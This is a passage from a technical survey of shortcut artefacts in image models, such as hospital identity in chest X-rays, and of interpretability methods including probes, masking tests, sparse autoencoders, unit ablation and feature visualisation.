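Heatmaps can mislead, so the researchers also changed the images. Cutting out the tag substantially weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also used a shortcut, the padding at the edges of images. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut, and found it only after an algorithm sorted the heatmaps into clusters. Changing the padding then had a strong effect on the network's output. Deep networks can also respond to the watermark. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* trained one to separate PASCAL VOC horses from ImageNet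 photographs, and its heatmaps highlighted watermarks as well as bars, grids and fences.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

The artefact in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was the hospital where each X-ray was taken. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai scans, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

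AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased scan above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A convolutional network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from both places but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. It also scored lower on each training hospital alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score was higher because many of its comparisons paired a diseased Mount Sinai scan with a healthy NIH scan, and knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank such a pair correctly. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861.

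These results could still reflect differences between the patients, so Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
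|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks trained on data with a stronger link between hospital and pneumonia did better on scans from familiar hospitals, but every unbalanced network did worse than the balanced one on scans from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia. Still, these results are better evidence than the overall drop in performance that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the design kept the overall disease rate and the number of patients from each hospital fixed.

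The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but the network could also identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan, on average, so painting over the tokens would not have hidden the source. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used different makes of scanner and one stored its images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they went back to the images.

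### Models trained without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that foundation models can learn shortcuts even though they train without class labels. They trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the representation from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. The diseased scans all came from one collection on GitHub, and most of the healthy ones came from the NIH. Accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. The classifier labelled every NIH scan correctly, but it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy patients from the GitHub collection. The test set included only 25 such patients, so the exact rate is uncertain.

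To find the cause, the researchers used a method that breaks down the similarity of two representations into contributions from pairs of image regions. PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 scans as similar largely because both had writing on them. The ordinary CLIP model likewise represented pictures of garbage trucks as similar largely because they had the same logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, CLIP's accuracy on eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of a supervised network of the same design fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%.

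Kauffmann and colleagues trace these shortcuts mainly to the training objective. Writing in a picture often helps CLIP match the picture to its caption. Two self-supervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, ignored the logo, but in pictures of people holding fish they responded to the people. The people tend to be in the middle, so they appear in both of the crops that these models learn to match. On fish pictures that all contained people, Barlow Twins dropped from 83.1% to 75.6%.

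### Predicting the metadata from the representation

The easiest check is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the artefact from the model's activations. This requires only images with metadata, such as the hospital, the camera or the compression setting.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) did this for 47 image models in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They saved photographs at six JPEG compression settings, most of them hard to tell apart by eye. For the best models trained with text, a probe identified the setting more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Probes also identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine options, more than 20% of the time for every model trained with text and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing. Self-supervised models generally retained less of this information. One likely reason is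 that their training recolours and blurs the images, which stops such traces from being useful. When Ramos and colleagues added changes of this kind to the training of a CLIP-style model, its representation held much less information about processing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP is trained without heavy changes of this kind and still retains relatively little about compression.

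A probe can succeed without detecting the artefact itself. For example, if bird photographers favour long lenses, a probe for focal length can work by recognising birds. To limit this, Ramos and colleagues removed nearly all the information about each picture's subject by blanking out 95% of the picture before testing for camera properties. The probes were more accurate on whole pictures, so the link between camera and subject probably helps them.

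A probe can also succeed on an untrained network, as Hermann and Lampinen found for shape and colour. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used probes to predict where a brain scan was taken, scoring them from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Probes on two pretrained models scored 0.948 and 0.926, and a probe on an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.956. A probe applied directly to the scan, shrunk to a grid of 12 by 12 by 12 values, scored 0.95. This is a preprint that tests only two pretrained models, but its results are a good reason to run every metadata probe on an untrained network and on the raw image as well. If all three probes succeed equally, the artefact is a property of the scans, and any model that receives them can pick it up.

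Probes are also limited to features that someone has recorded. If the metadata do not mention rulers, researchers cannot use them to train a probe for rulers. Even when a linear probe fails, the representation may still contain the information in a nonlinear form.

### Masking the artefact

Researchers can test whether a model uses an artefact by covering it and seeing whether the answer changes, as with the source tag on the horses. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* tested networks that identify frontal X-rays. A network trained on scans with writing on them became less accurate when the writing was removed, while networks trained on scans without writing did well whether the text had been painted over or covered with boxes.

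When nobody knows what the artefact is, researchers can instead cover the part of the image that contains the genuine evidence. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the lungs in chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Networks trained and tested with a rectangle over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple classifier that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on whole scans did better on scans without lungs than on scans that showed only the lungs.

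Some of those networks may have relied on real signs of disease, since fluid can collect around the lungs, where a tight mask leaves it visible, and an enlarged heart lies partly outside them. A mask can also create a shortcut. In the same study, some networks were used to detect glaucoma in pictures that showed only the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Slightly enlarging the visible area for one class raised the AUC to 1.0. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so a network can rely on the wrong property of the right part of the picture.

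As with silhouettes, a model may fail on masked images only because they look unfamiliar, so a fair comparison requires images with an equally large patch masked elsewhere.

### Inserting the artefact into clean images

Inserting an artefact avoids some of these problems because the object remains visible. If adding a watermark to a photo of a car makes the model label it "horse", the watermark affects the output. For a summary measure, the experimenter can add the artefact to every test image, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the logo, so that it no longer carries information about the class.

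The result depends on which images receive the artefact. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar representations and taking their majority class. In one condition, similar to a standard robustness test, all the training pictures had a different compression setting from the test picture, and accuracy barely changed. In another, pictures of the wrong classes shared the test picture's setting and pictures of the right class did not. For some models, accuracy then fell sharply because pictures with matching compression counted as more similar, an effect the standard test would have missed.

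Insertion can also miss an artefact when the other evidence is strong. A watermark may not change the model's answer for a clear photograph of a car, yet still decide it for a blurred one. Some artefacts are also hard to add convincingly. A technician's token is easy to paste in, but a scanner leaves traces across the whole image. Ramos and colleagues avoided this problem for cameras by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested whether models, given one photograph, could find its match among pictures of other things. Some models almost always found it when those pictures came from the other type of camera, but succeeded less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

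### Testing on images from another source

The last check is to test the model on images from elsewhere, which doesn't require guessing what the artefact is. If the link between artefact and label is particular to one collection, performance should drop. The COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on a dataset from a single region showed a similar gap, although the researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in such a dataset. Held-out images from the same source wouldn't have revealed the shortcuts, because they carry the same artefacts.

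ObjectNet is a more controlled set of everyday photographs. People photographed household objects at home, using assigned backgrounds, viewpoints and orientations so that none of these would be associated with particular classes. A model could do poorly on these images because it relies on background or because it has difficulty with unusual views. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing images that differ only in background or only in view.

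A drop in performance can also have causes other than an artefact. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they assign labels, and Zech and colleagues note that their labels for Mount Sinai counted pneumonia more liberally than those for the other hospitals. A good result can also be misleading. Drains treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in X-rays of collapsed lungs at most hospitals. A network that detects the drain may pass a test on outside data but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

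If no outside images are available, researchers can regroup the existing ones by whether the marker and the disease agree. In the example of the 1,000 scans, they disagree in 50. The marker rule gets all 50 wrong and the sign rule gets about 40 right, a difference that the overall accuracy of 95% does not show. Regrouping requires a record of which scans contain the marker.

### Artefacts that are encoded but not used

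A representation can contain an artefact that a classifier ignores, just as a network can encode a cat's shape without using it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore warns against treating a probe's success in identifying the scanner or hospital as proof of a shortcut. For example, if a representation stores each scan as (sign, marker), where the sign is 0 or 1 and the marker is 0 or 2, a probe can recover the marker even when a classifier gives it a weight of zero.

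The marker is harmless for that classifier as long as nobody retrains it. But a search for similar scans has no such weights, so the marker affects which scans match. A diseased scan without the marker, at (1, 0), is a distance of 2 from a diseased scan with the marker, at (1, 2), but a distance of 1 from a healthy scan without it, at (0, 0), so its nearest match is the healthy scan.

Studies of models for tissue samples report this pattern. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical centre shaped the representations of ten such models more than the biology did. Cancer classifiers built on these models made mistakes by confusing images with those of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later study of 20 models, in which none was fully robust to the centre, although models with more training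 data tended to do better.

An encoded artefact also matters when someone trains a new classifier on the representation, which is the purpose of foundation models. If the artefact predicts the label in the new data, the classifier can give it a large weight even if every earlier classifier ignored it, so checks on one classifier don't apply to the next. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) finds that pretrained image models reduce the number of labelled examples a task needs but do not solve the problem of shortcuts.

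The review warns that removing every trace of the artefact from the representation can discard genuine medical information, because the hospital may be linked to how severe a disease is as well as to the make of the scanner. When Rahbar removed the directions that identified the scanning site, classifiers that assign one label to a whole scan did no worse, but the model became worse at outlining brain regions.

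## Choosing the internal units to examine and checking that the model uses them

Behavioural tests can show that a model relies on wheels or on a watermark, but not whether any part of the model corresponds to wheels. To find out, researchers must choose which units to examine, and the choice affects what they find. They can examine individual neurons or other directions, and a layer of 768 neurons contains infinitely many directions. In code B of the toy model with cats and elephant skin, both neurons look muddled, although two other directions are perfectly clear. Even a clear unit may have no effect on the output, so researchers must check separately that the model uses it.

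### Neurons, labelled directions and learned dictionaries

Examining single neurons assumes that the network's own axes line up with visual features. Klindt and colleagues note the common explanation that they sometimes do because networks apply a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from other directions. Neurons also need no further training, so they are clearly part of the model rather than products of the method used to find them. The assumption fails for polysemantic neurons, and it can't hold throughout a layer that encodes more features than it has neurons.

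Researchers can also start from a concept and fit a direction to it. For example, they can train a linear probe to tell images with wheels from images without them, and treat the probe's weights as the unit. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a well-known method of this type, then measures how sensitive a class score is to the concept's direction. The approach assumes that the concept corresponds to one direction and that the two sets of images differ only in the concept. If most of the images with wheels also show tarmac, the fitted direction will partly detect tarmac. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) adds that the relevant cues may be too local, too entangled or too specific to a dataset for anyone to list in advance.

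Labelled directions are also weak evidence of perspicuity. If any fitted direction counted as a unit, every feature that a linear classifier can read out would count as exposed, and "exposed" would mean the same as "encoded". Labelled directions are more useful for testing whether a model encodes and uses a feature chosen in advance.

Dictionary methods learn a set of directions from the activations alone, without labels. They assume that each representation combines a few of these directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are now the most common method of this kind for vision transformers.

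### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector of activations, e, and rewrites it as a code, z, with more numbers, most of which should be zero. Sharma's SAE, for example, turns 768 numbers into 8,192. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the code is

z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc).

The calculation has four steps.

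1. Subtract b_pre, a vector near the centre of the training activations, so that the code describes how e differs from a typical activation.
2. Multiply the result by the matrix W_enc. Each of its rows is a direction, and the product is one weighted sum per unit.
3. Add b_enc, which holds one number per unit. A negative number acts as a threshold that the weighted sum has to exceed.
4. Apply the function σ, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

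The SAE then reconstructs the original activations as

ê = W_dec z + b_pre.

Column k of W_dec is the direction d_k that unit k adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation z_k. The unit also has a second direction, row k of W_enc, which determines when it responds. Training can make the two directions similar, but the formulas allow them to differ.

In the earlier example of wheels, fur and beaks in two neurons, suppose the three feature directions are both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, and the other terms are zero. The code then consists of the earlier read-outs, with negative values set to zero. For a patch with only a wheel, the code is (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. For a patch with a wheel and fur, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), which is half the length of the original activation vector.

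Training adjusts the matrices to reduce a loss, which for a basic SAE is

loss = ‖e − ê‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second penalises activity in the code. The number λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0.1, the wheel patch has a loss of 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, and the patch with a wheel and fur has a loss of 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also includes an optional term that reduces the number of units that never become active.

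The penalty grows with the strength of activations as well as their number, so the SAE tends to understate how strongly a feature is present. For example, if the wheel unit's activation drops from 1 to 0.95, the reconstruction error rises from 0 to 0.0025 but the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.095, so the total loss falls from 0.1 to 0.0975. The TopK variant avoids this by keeping only the k largest weighted sums and setting the rest to zero, which removes the need for a penalty. However, it uses the same k for every patch, whether the patch shows plain sky or a crowded street.

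Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) vary widely in how sparse they are. In the experiments of Chiaburu and colleagues, about half the units of the basic SAEs were active at a time, compared with a fifth for TopK SAEs. A third design, which selects units one after another, had less than 1% active.

### Training on patches or on whole images

Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image. An SAE for whole images trains on this token or on the average of the patch tokens. An SAE can also train on each patch token separately, which gives it a couple of hundred examples per image and shows where each unit responds. To describe a whole image with patch-level units, Chiaburu and colleagues take each unit's highest activation across all patches.

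However, a unit may respond at one patch because of something in another, since attention carries information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced each activation back to the image patches that caused it. A unit they labelled "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but it responded only when spilled pills and a frowning face appeared together elsewhere in the picture. To check the method, they added patches to a blank image in order of importance. Ranking patches by their causal contribution restored a unit's activation better than ranking them by how active the unit was at each patch.

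The researchers then inspected the first 100 units in each layer of a CLIP model by hand. Such mismatches were rare in early layers but affected about 14% of the units in layer 22. The judgements were subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result is a reason not to name a late-layer unit from the highlighted patch alone.

### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network's representations are weighted sums of directions and that each direction stands for a concept people can interpret. *From Flat to Hierarchical* states three conditions for such a sum.

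- The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has many more directions than the layer has neurons.
- The directions are nearly orthogonal. If each has length 1, then |d_i · d_j| ≤ ε for every pair, where ε is small.
- The code is sparse, so only a few directions are active for any one input.

The conditions depend on one another. Directions that outnumber the neurons can't all be at right angles, so reading out one feature also picks up a little of the others. Suppose ε is 0.05 and ten features are active at strength 1. The other nine can change the read-out of the tenth by at most 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, which leaves it clearly visible. With 100 active features, the interference could reach 4.95, far more than the feature's own strength. A layer with hundreds of neurons has room for an enormous number of nearly orthogonal directions. The example with wheels, fur and beaks fails so easily because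 it has only two neurons and its directions overlap by 0.5.

Chiaburu and colleagues argue that the three conditions may be necessary for the hypothesis but are not sufficient, because none of them involves people. A network may encode non-robust features, which predict the class but are invisible to people. An SAE could recover each one as a separate unit and meet all three conditions, even though nobody would recognise the units.

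The loss can also favour units that mix visual features. Suppose that wheels have the direction (1, 0) and tarmac (0, 1), and that both are present at strength 1, so the activation vector is (1, 1). With one unit for each feature, the activations in the code add up to 2. A single unit with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. If wheels and tarmac always occur together, the loss is therefore lower with one unit for wheels on tarmac than with a separate unit for each. One unit in Sharma's aircraft SAE may be an example. It responds mainly to rear landing gear, but all 50 of its top patches come from pictures of Boeing 737s.

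Measurements on real SAEs also show that the conditions are distinct from interpretability. Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of SAE design, image model and dataset. All of them reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but reconstruction quality did not predict how well a language model could describe the units. The sparser codes also had more overlapping directions, whereas the hypothesis calls for sparse codes and little overlap. That pattern may reflect the particular SAE designs more than sparsity in general, since the comparison included only three.

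### Whether the choice of unit makes a difference to people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared neurons with dictionary directions in three experiments with people. They started with 80 neurons from across the layers of a ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and split the layer's activations for those images into ten directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation vector only by adding directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

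Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and then chose which of two new images belonged with the strong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, which would be 50% from guessing.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| Weak images matched to the classes of the strong ones | 76.2 | 85.1 |
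| Photographs combined with synthetic images | 74.1 | 80.0 |

The second version matches the classes to make it harder for participants to answer without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if none of the strong images shows a monkey and many of the weak ones do, a participant can reject a picture of a monkey on that basis alone. The researchers could match the classes only roughly for some units. The directions had a larger advantage in this version, but the difference between the versions was not statistically significant. In all three experiments, the advantage grew towards the deeper layers.

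These results show that a ResNet-50 has clearer units than single neurons, but not that SAEs are better, because a dictionary of ten directions from 300 images is neither overcomplete nor an SAE. Colin and colleagues also caution that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, which is only a loose proxy for understanding the unit.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides more direct evidence for SAEs. Raters judged examples of SAE units and neurons from every layer of a vision transformer without knowing which was which, and scored each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the SAE units more interpretable than the neurons in all layers. Units in the middle layers scored lower than those in early and late layers. Some responded to things people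 seldom name, such as the gap between two objects.

An SAE isn't always the best way to find such directions. Klindt and colleagues found directions that were clearer than individual neurons by clustering activations, and a simple SAE on the same early layer scored lower than clustering on their automatic index. Clustering scored about as well with 128 directions as with 512 in that layer, which has 256 neurons, so the improvement there didn't depend on having more directions than neurons. They had human judgements only for neurons, so people haven't confirmed these comparisons.

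### Different training runs, different units

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can produce different units. A unit that appears in only one run may reflect that run's random start rather than the model.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether units from different runs do the same thing. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired each unit in one SAE with a unit in another so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. He then removed a unit by subtracting its contribution from every token and running the model's remaining layers. The result was a change in the model's output, δ. Removing its partner gave another change, δ′. The error is

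error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. A partner whose effect had the right direction but half the size would just pass.

The share of pairs that passed was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. When Li shuffled the pairs, none passed. Loosening the limit to 0.5 raised the 12% only to 16%. Of the 640 units he sampled in each setting, 50, 211 and 368, respectively, had a partner that passed in all four other SAEs.

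Some pairs may fail because a single unit in one SAE corresponds to several in another. To test this, Li replaced the partner unit with a weighted combination of all the units in the second SAE. This raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, so such one-to-many matches account for few of the failures.

Two units can have similar directions and still fail as a pair because they respond to different parts of the images. Before the later layers run, the same error is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity of the units' activations across the image tokens, and r is the ratio of the units' overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the strengths equal, the error is 2 − 2ρ, which is at most 0.25 only if ρ is at least 0.875.

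The SAEs in this experiment were trained on only 4,000 images, and more data might make their units more reproducible. In language models, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the share of unstable units falls with training but levels off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. According to the same paper, units that don't recur can still have plausible explanations. A convincing set of top images therefore doesn't show that a unit is reproducible.

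Archetypal SAEs require each direction to be a weighted average of typical activations. Their inventors reported much more agreement between training runs, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this agreement to the runs starting from identical dictionaries. When they started the runs from different random dictionaries on a language model, the archetypal SAEs ended about twice as far apart as ordinary TopK SAEs.

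They also found a fault in the usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between directions. When vectors share a large offset from zero, the angles between them are small, whatever the vectors represent. For DINOv2, the centres of activation clusters had an average cosine similarity of 0.298, which fell to about zero after the researchers subtracted the mean. A report that dictionaries are stable therefore counts as evidence only if its tests used different starting points and centred activations.

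An unstable unit can still be useful, because two dictionaries might describe the same part of a representation along different axes, as codes A and B do. But a claim that a model has a unit for wheels is much stronger if the unit reappears in several runs and removing it has the same effect each time.

### Features that are not single directions

The other objection is to the assumption that each concept corresponds to a single direction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites counterexamples from earlier research, in which some concepts form hierarchies, some need several dimensions, and some can't be read out linearly. Chiaburu and colleagues cite Bhalla and others (2026), who argue for studying concept manifolds, which are continuous surfaces in the space of activations, instead of individual directions.

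The orientation of a curve illustrates the problem. A network could store the angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), which places all orientations on a circle. No single direction distinguishes all of them. Projecting onto (1, 0), for example, gives the same value for 60° and −60°. An SAE with non-negative activations needs several units to cover the circle, each responding to a range of angles. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports such curve units in the second layer of a vision transformer, each responding to a particular angle and together covering all angles. People can recognise what each unit responds to, but the property they would name, the direction in which a curve bends, is spread over the whole group.

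Hierarchies cause a different difficulty. A picture of a poodle also shows a dog and an animal, and a network may keep the directions for different levels at right angles while directions within a level overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that existing SAEs did not faithfully represent this structure in artificial data. It proposes an SAE that picks the direction closest to the activations, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. The new SAE preserved the structure. It changes how the code is found, but each unit still adds a single direction to the reconstruction.

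### Estimating importance from gradients

Once a unit has been chosen, the quickest estimate of its importance is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

importance = z_k × ∂y/∂z_k.

Here y is an output such as the score for "bicycle", and the gradient measures how fast y changes as z_k changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all units. Some researchers measure the activation from its median across the dataset instead of from zero.

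The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate down to the reference value. This assumption can fail, as in a toy model whose bicycle score is the sum of a wheel unit w and a handlebar unit h, capped at 1.

| w | h | Score | Gradient estimate for w | Fall after removing w | Fall after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
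| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the estimate is exact. In the second, the score is already at its maximum, so a small change in w doesn't change it, and the estimate misses an effect that removal shows. In the third, either unit is enough on its own, so only removing both shows that the model relies on them.

Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used gradients to choose the most important SAE units in each layer, and measured how much of the class score those units reproduced on their own. For a supervised transformer, the selected units accounted for 74.2% of the score, averaged over selections of different sizes. With a correction for noisy gradients, the figure rose to 94.1%. The method of estimating importance can therefore change which units appear to matter.

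With the correction, SAE units did much better than neurons on this test. Neurons accounted for 61.4% of the score in the supervised model. The gap between SAE units and neurons was larger in DINOv2 (85.1% for SAE units, 42.8% for neurons) and CLIP (82.3% and 32.4%). This is evidence that a modest number of SAE units, at least as a group, can capture much of what the model uses.

Important units aren't always ones that people would name. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to find which patch-level units contribute to a whole-image unit. In one case, the highest-scoring unit represented "elsewhere", a concept that helps indicate whether an object is present.

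### Removing a unit

Removing a unit directly tests its effect on the model's output. In an SAE, researchers can set the unit's activation to zero, decode the edited code and pass the result to the next layer. But this replaces the original activations with a reconstruction, whose errors can also change the output. Sharma therefore compares the output with that of a run that uses the SAE's reconstruction with no unit removed. Li avoids the problem by subtracting only the unit's contribution from the original activations.

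Removing almost anything can disturb a network, so the test also needs a comparison with other units. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a measure called ablation specificity and calculates it in a toy model whose true features are known. The experimenter removes the unit matched to one feature and divides the fall in that feature's output by the average change in all the others. A high ratio means that the unit mainly affects its own feature, while a ratio near 1 could mean general damage. According to the paper, even a unit with exactly the right direction needs this test, because the match doesn't show what the direction does.

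To compare the units used in their experiments with people, Colin and colleagues removed each one from the 300 images that activated it most and measured the average fall in the class score. The fall was larger for dictionary directions than for neurons, except in the earliest block of layers. One reason may be that a direction can combine many neurons, so removing it may take away more of the layer's activity. Comparing each removal with an equally large change in a random direction would help to rule this out.

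A foundation model has no class score to measure, so Li compared all the output tokens. This comparison shows whether a unit affects anything that a later classifier could use. Testing whether a particular classifier uses the unit requires running that classifier.

### Changing a unit's value

Removal is one point on a scale. Gu and colleagues multiply a unit's activation by a factor γ and add only the resulting change to the original activations:

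h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k d_k,

where h is the patch's representation. A factor of 0 removes the unit's contribution, 1 leaves the representation as it was, and 2 doubles the contribution. They apply this to the patches where the unit is most active and run the rest of the model. A separately trained decoder then turns the representation back into a picture, which makes the effect visible.

In a model applied to bird photographs, the images that most strongly activated one unit suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with the tail's position or a bird in flight. When the researchers increased the unit's activation, the tail in the reconstructed picture became whiter, which supports colour over the other two interpretations.

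To measure how much the edited pictures help, they asked a language model to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. Adding the edited pictures to examples of high and low activation improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, but by one or two percentage points at most. On birds with DINOv3, for example, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.8%. People might benefit more or less than the language model did.

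The edits were also less reliable than one would expect from the formula. Gu and colleagues checked whether the targeted unit's response changed in the intended direction. It did in 64.4% of cases for patch-level units, compared with about half by chance, and in 87.0% for whole-image units, which they changed by editing a combination of patch-level units. They attribute the failures to limitations of current SAEs and decoders. An edited picture is therefore useful evidence about a unit only if a check confirms that the unit changed as intended, and even then the decoder may have added details that did not come from the edit.

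### Recognisable units with little effect

Sharma's aircraft experiment shows how much a unit's appearance can differ from its effect. He trained a ConvNeXt network to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an SAE on the features from its last stage. He hand-picked eight units whose top patches showed recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each unit, he tested the 50 patches that activated it most, either by blurring the image around the patch or by removing the unit.

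| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the unit at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the unit everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random unit everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The units responded to parts of the image that affected the network's output. Removing these units had a measurable effect compared with removing random units, but the effect was only about one forty-sixth as large as that of blurring and never changed a prediction. Someone who saw only the top patches and the blurring results could easily conclude that the network identifies biplanes through its strut unit.

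However, blurring and removal test different things. Blurring covers up to nine of the 49 positions in the network's feature map and affects every unit that responds there. The struts may also activate several units that can replace one another, as in the last row of the bicycle table. In that case the network uses the struts even though no single unit is essential. Sharma favours this kind of explanation and suggests removing groups of related units together. If removing a group had a large effect, the evidence would be spread over several units. If it still had little effect, the units would probably be by-products of features that the network uses in some other form.

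Sharma tested only eight units from one network and chose them because they were recognisable, so the results can't be used to estimate how common this is. But the experiment does show that coherent top images, a sensible name and an important image region are not enough, even together, to establish that the model depends on a unit.

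## Artefacts in how a unit is shown to people

Sharma's strut unit was convincing because its top patches all showed struts. A unit's activation is a number, so people see the unit only through pictures, such as an image synthesised to activate it, a set of photographs that activate it strongly, or a heatmap. Each step in making these pictures can introduce a display artefact, a pattern that comes from the method rather than the unit. Most of the studies below test whether the pictures represent the model accurately, not which visual features people find salient.

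### Synthetic images

Feature visualisation creates an image for a unit from scratch. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the unit's activation. With no other constraint, the result is usually a fine pattern in which people recognise nothing. Researchers therefore add a penalty and search for the image x that maximises

activation(x) − λR(x).

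R(x) is high for unnatural images, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a hypothetical example, the search has only three candidate images.

| Image | Activation | R | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine pattern like television static | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Swirl of wheel-like fragments | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
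| Natural-looking wheel | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

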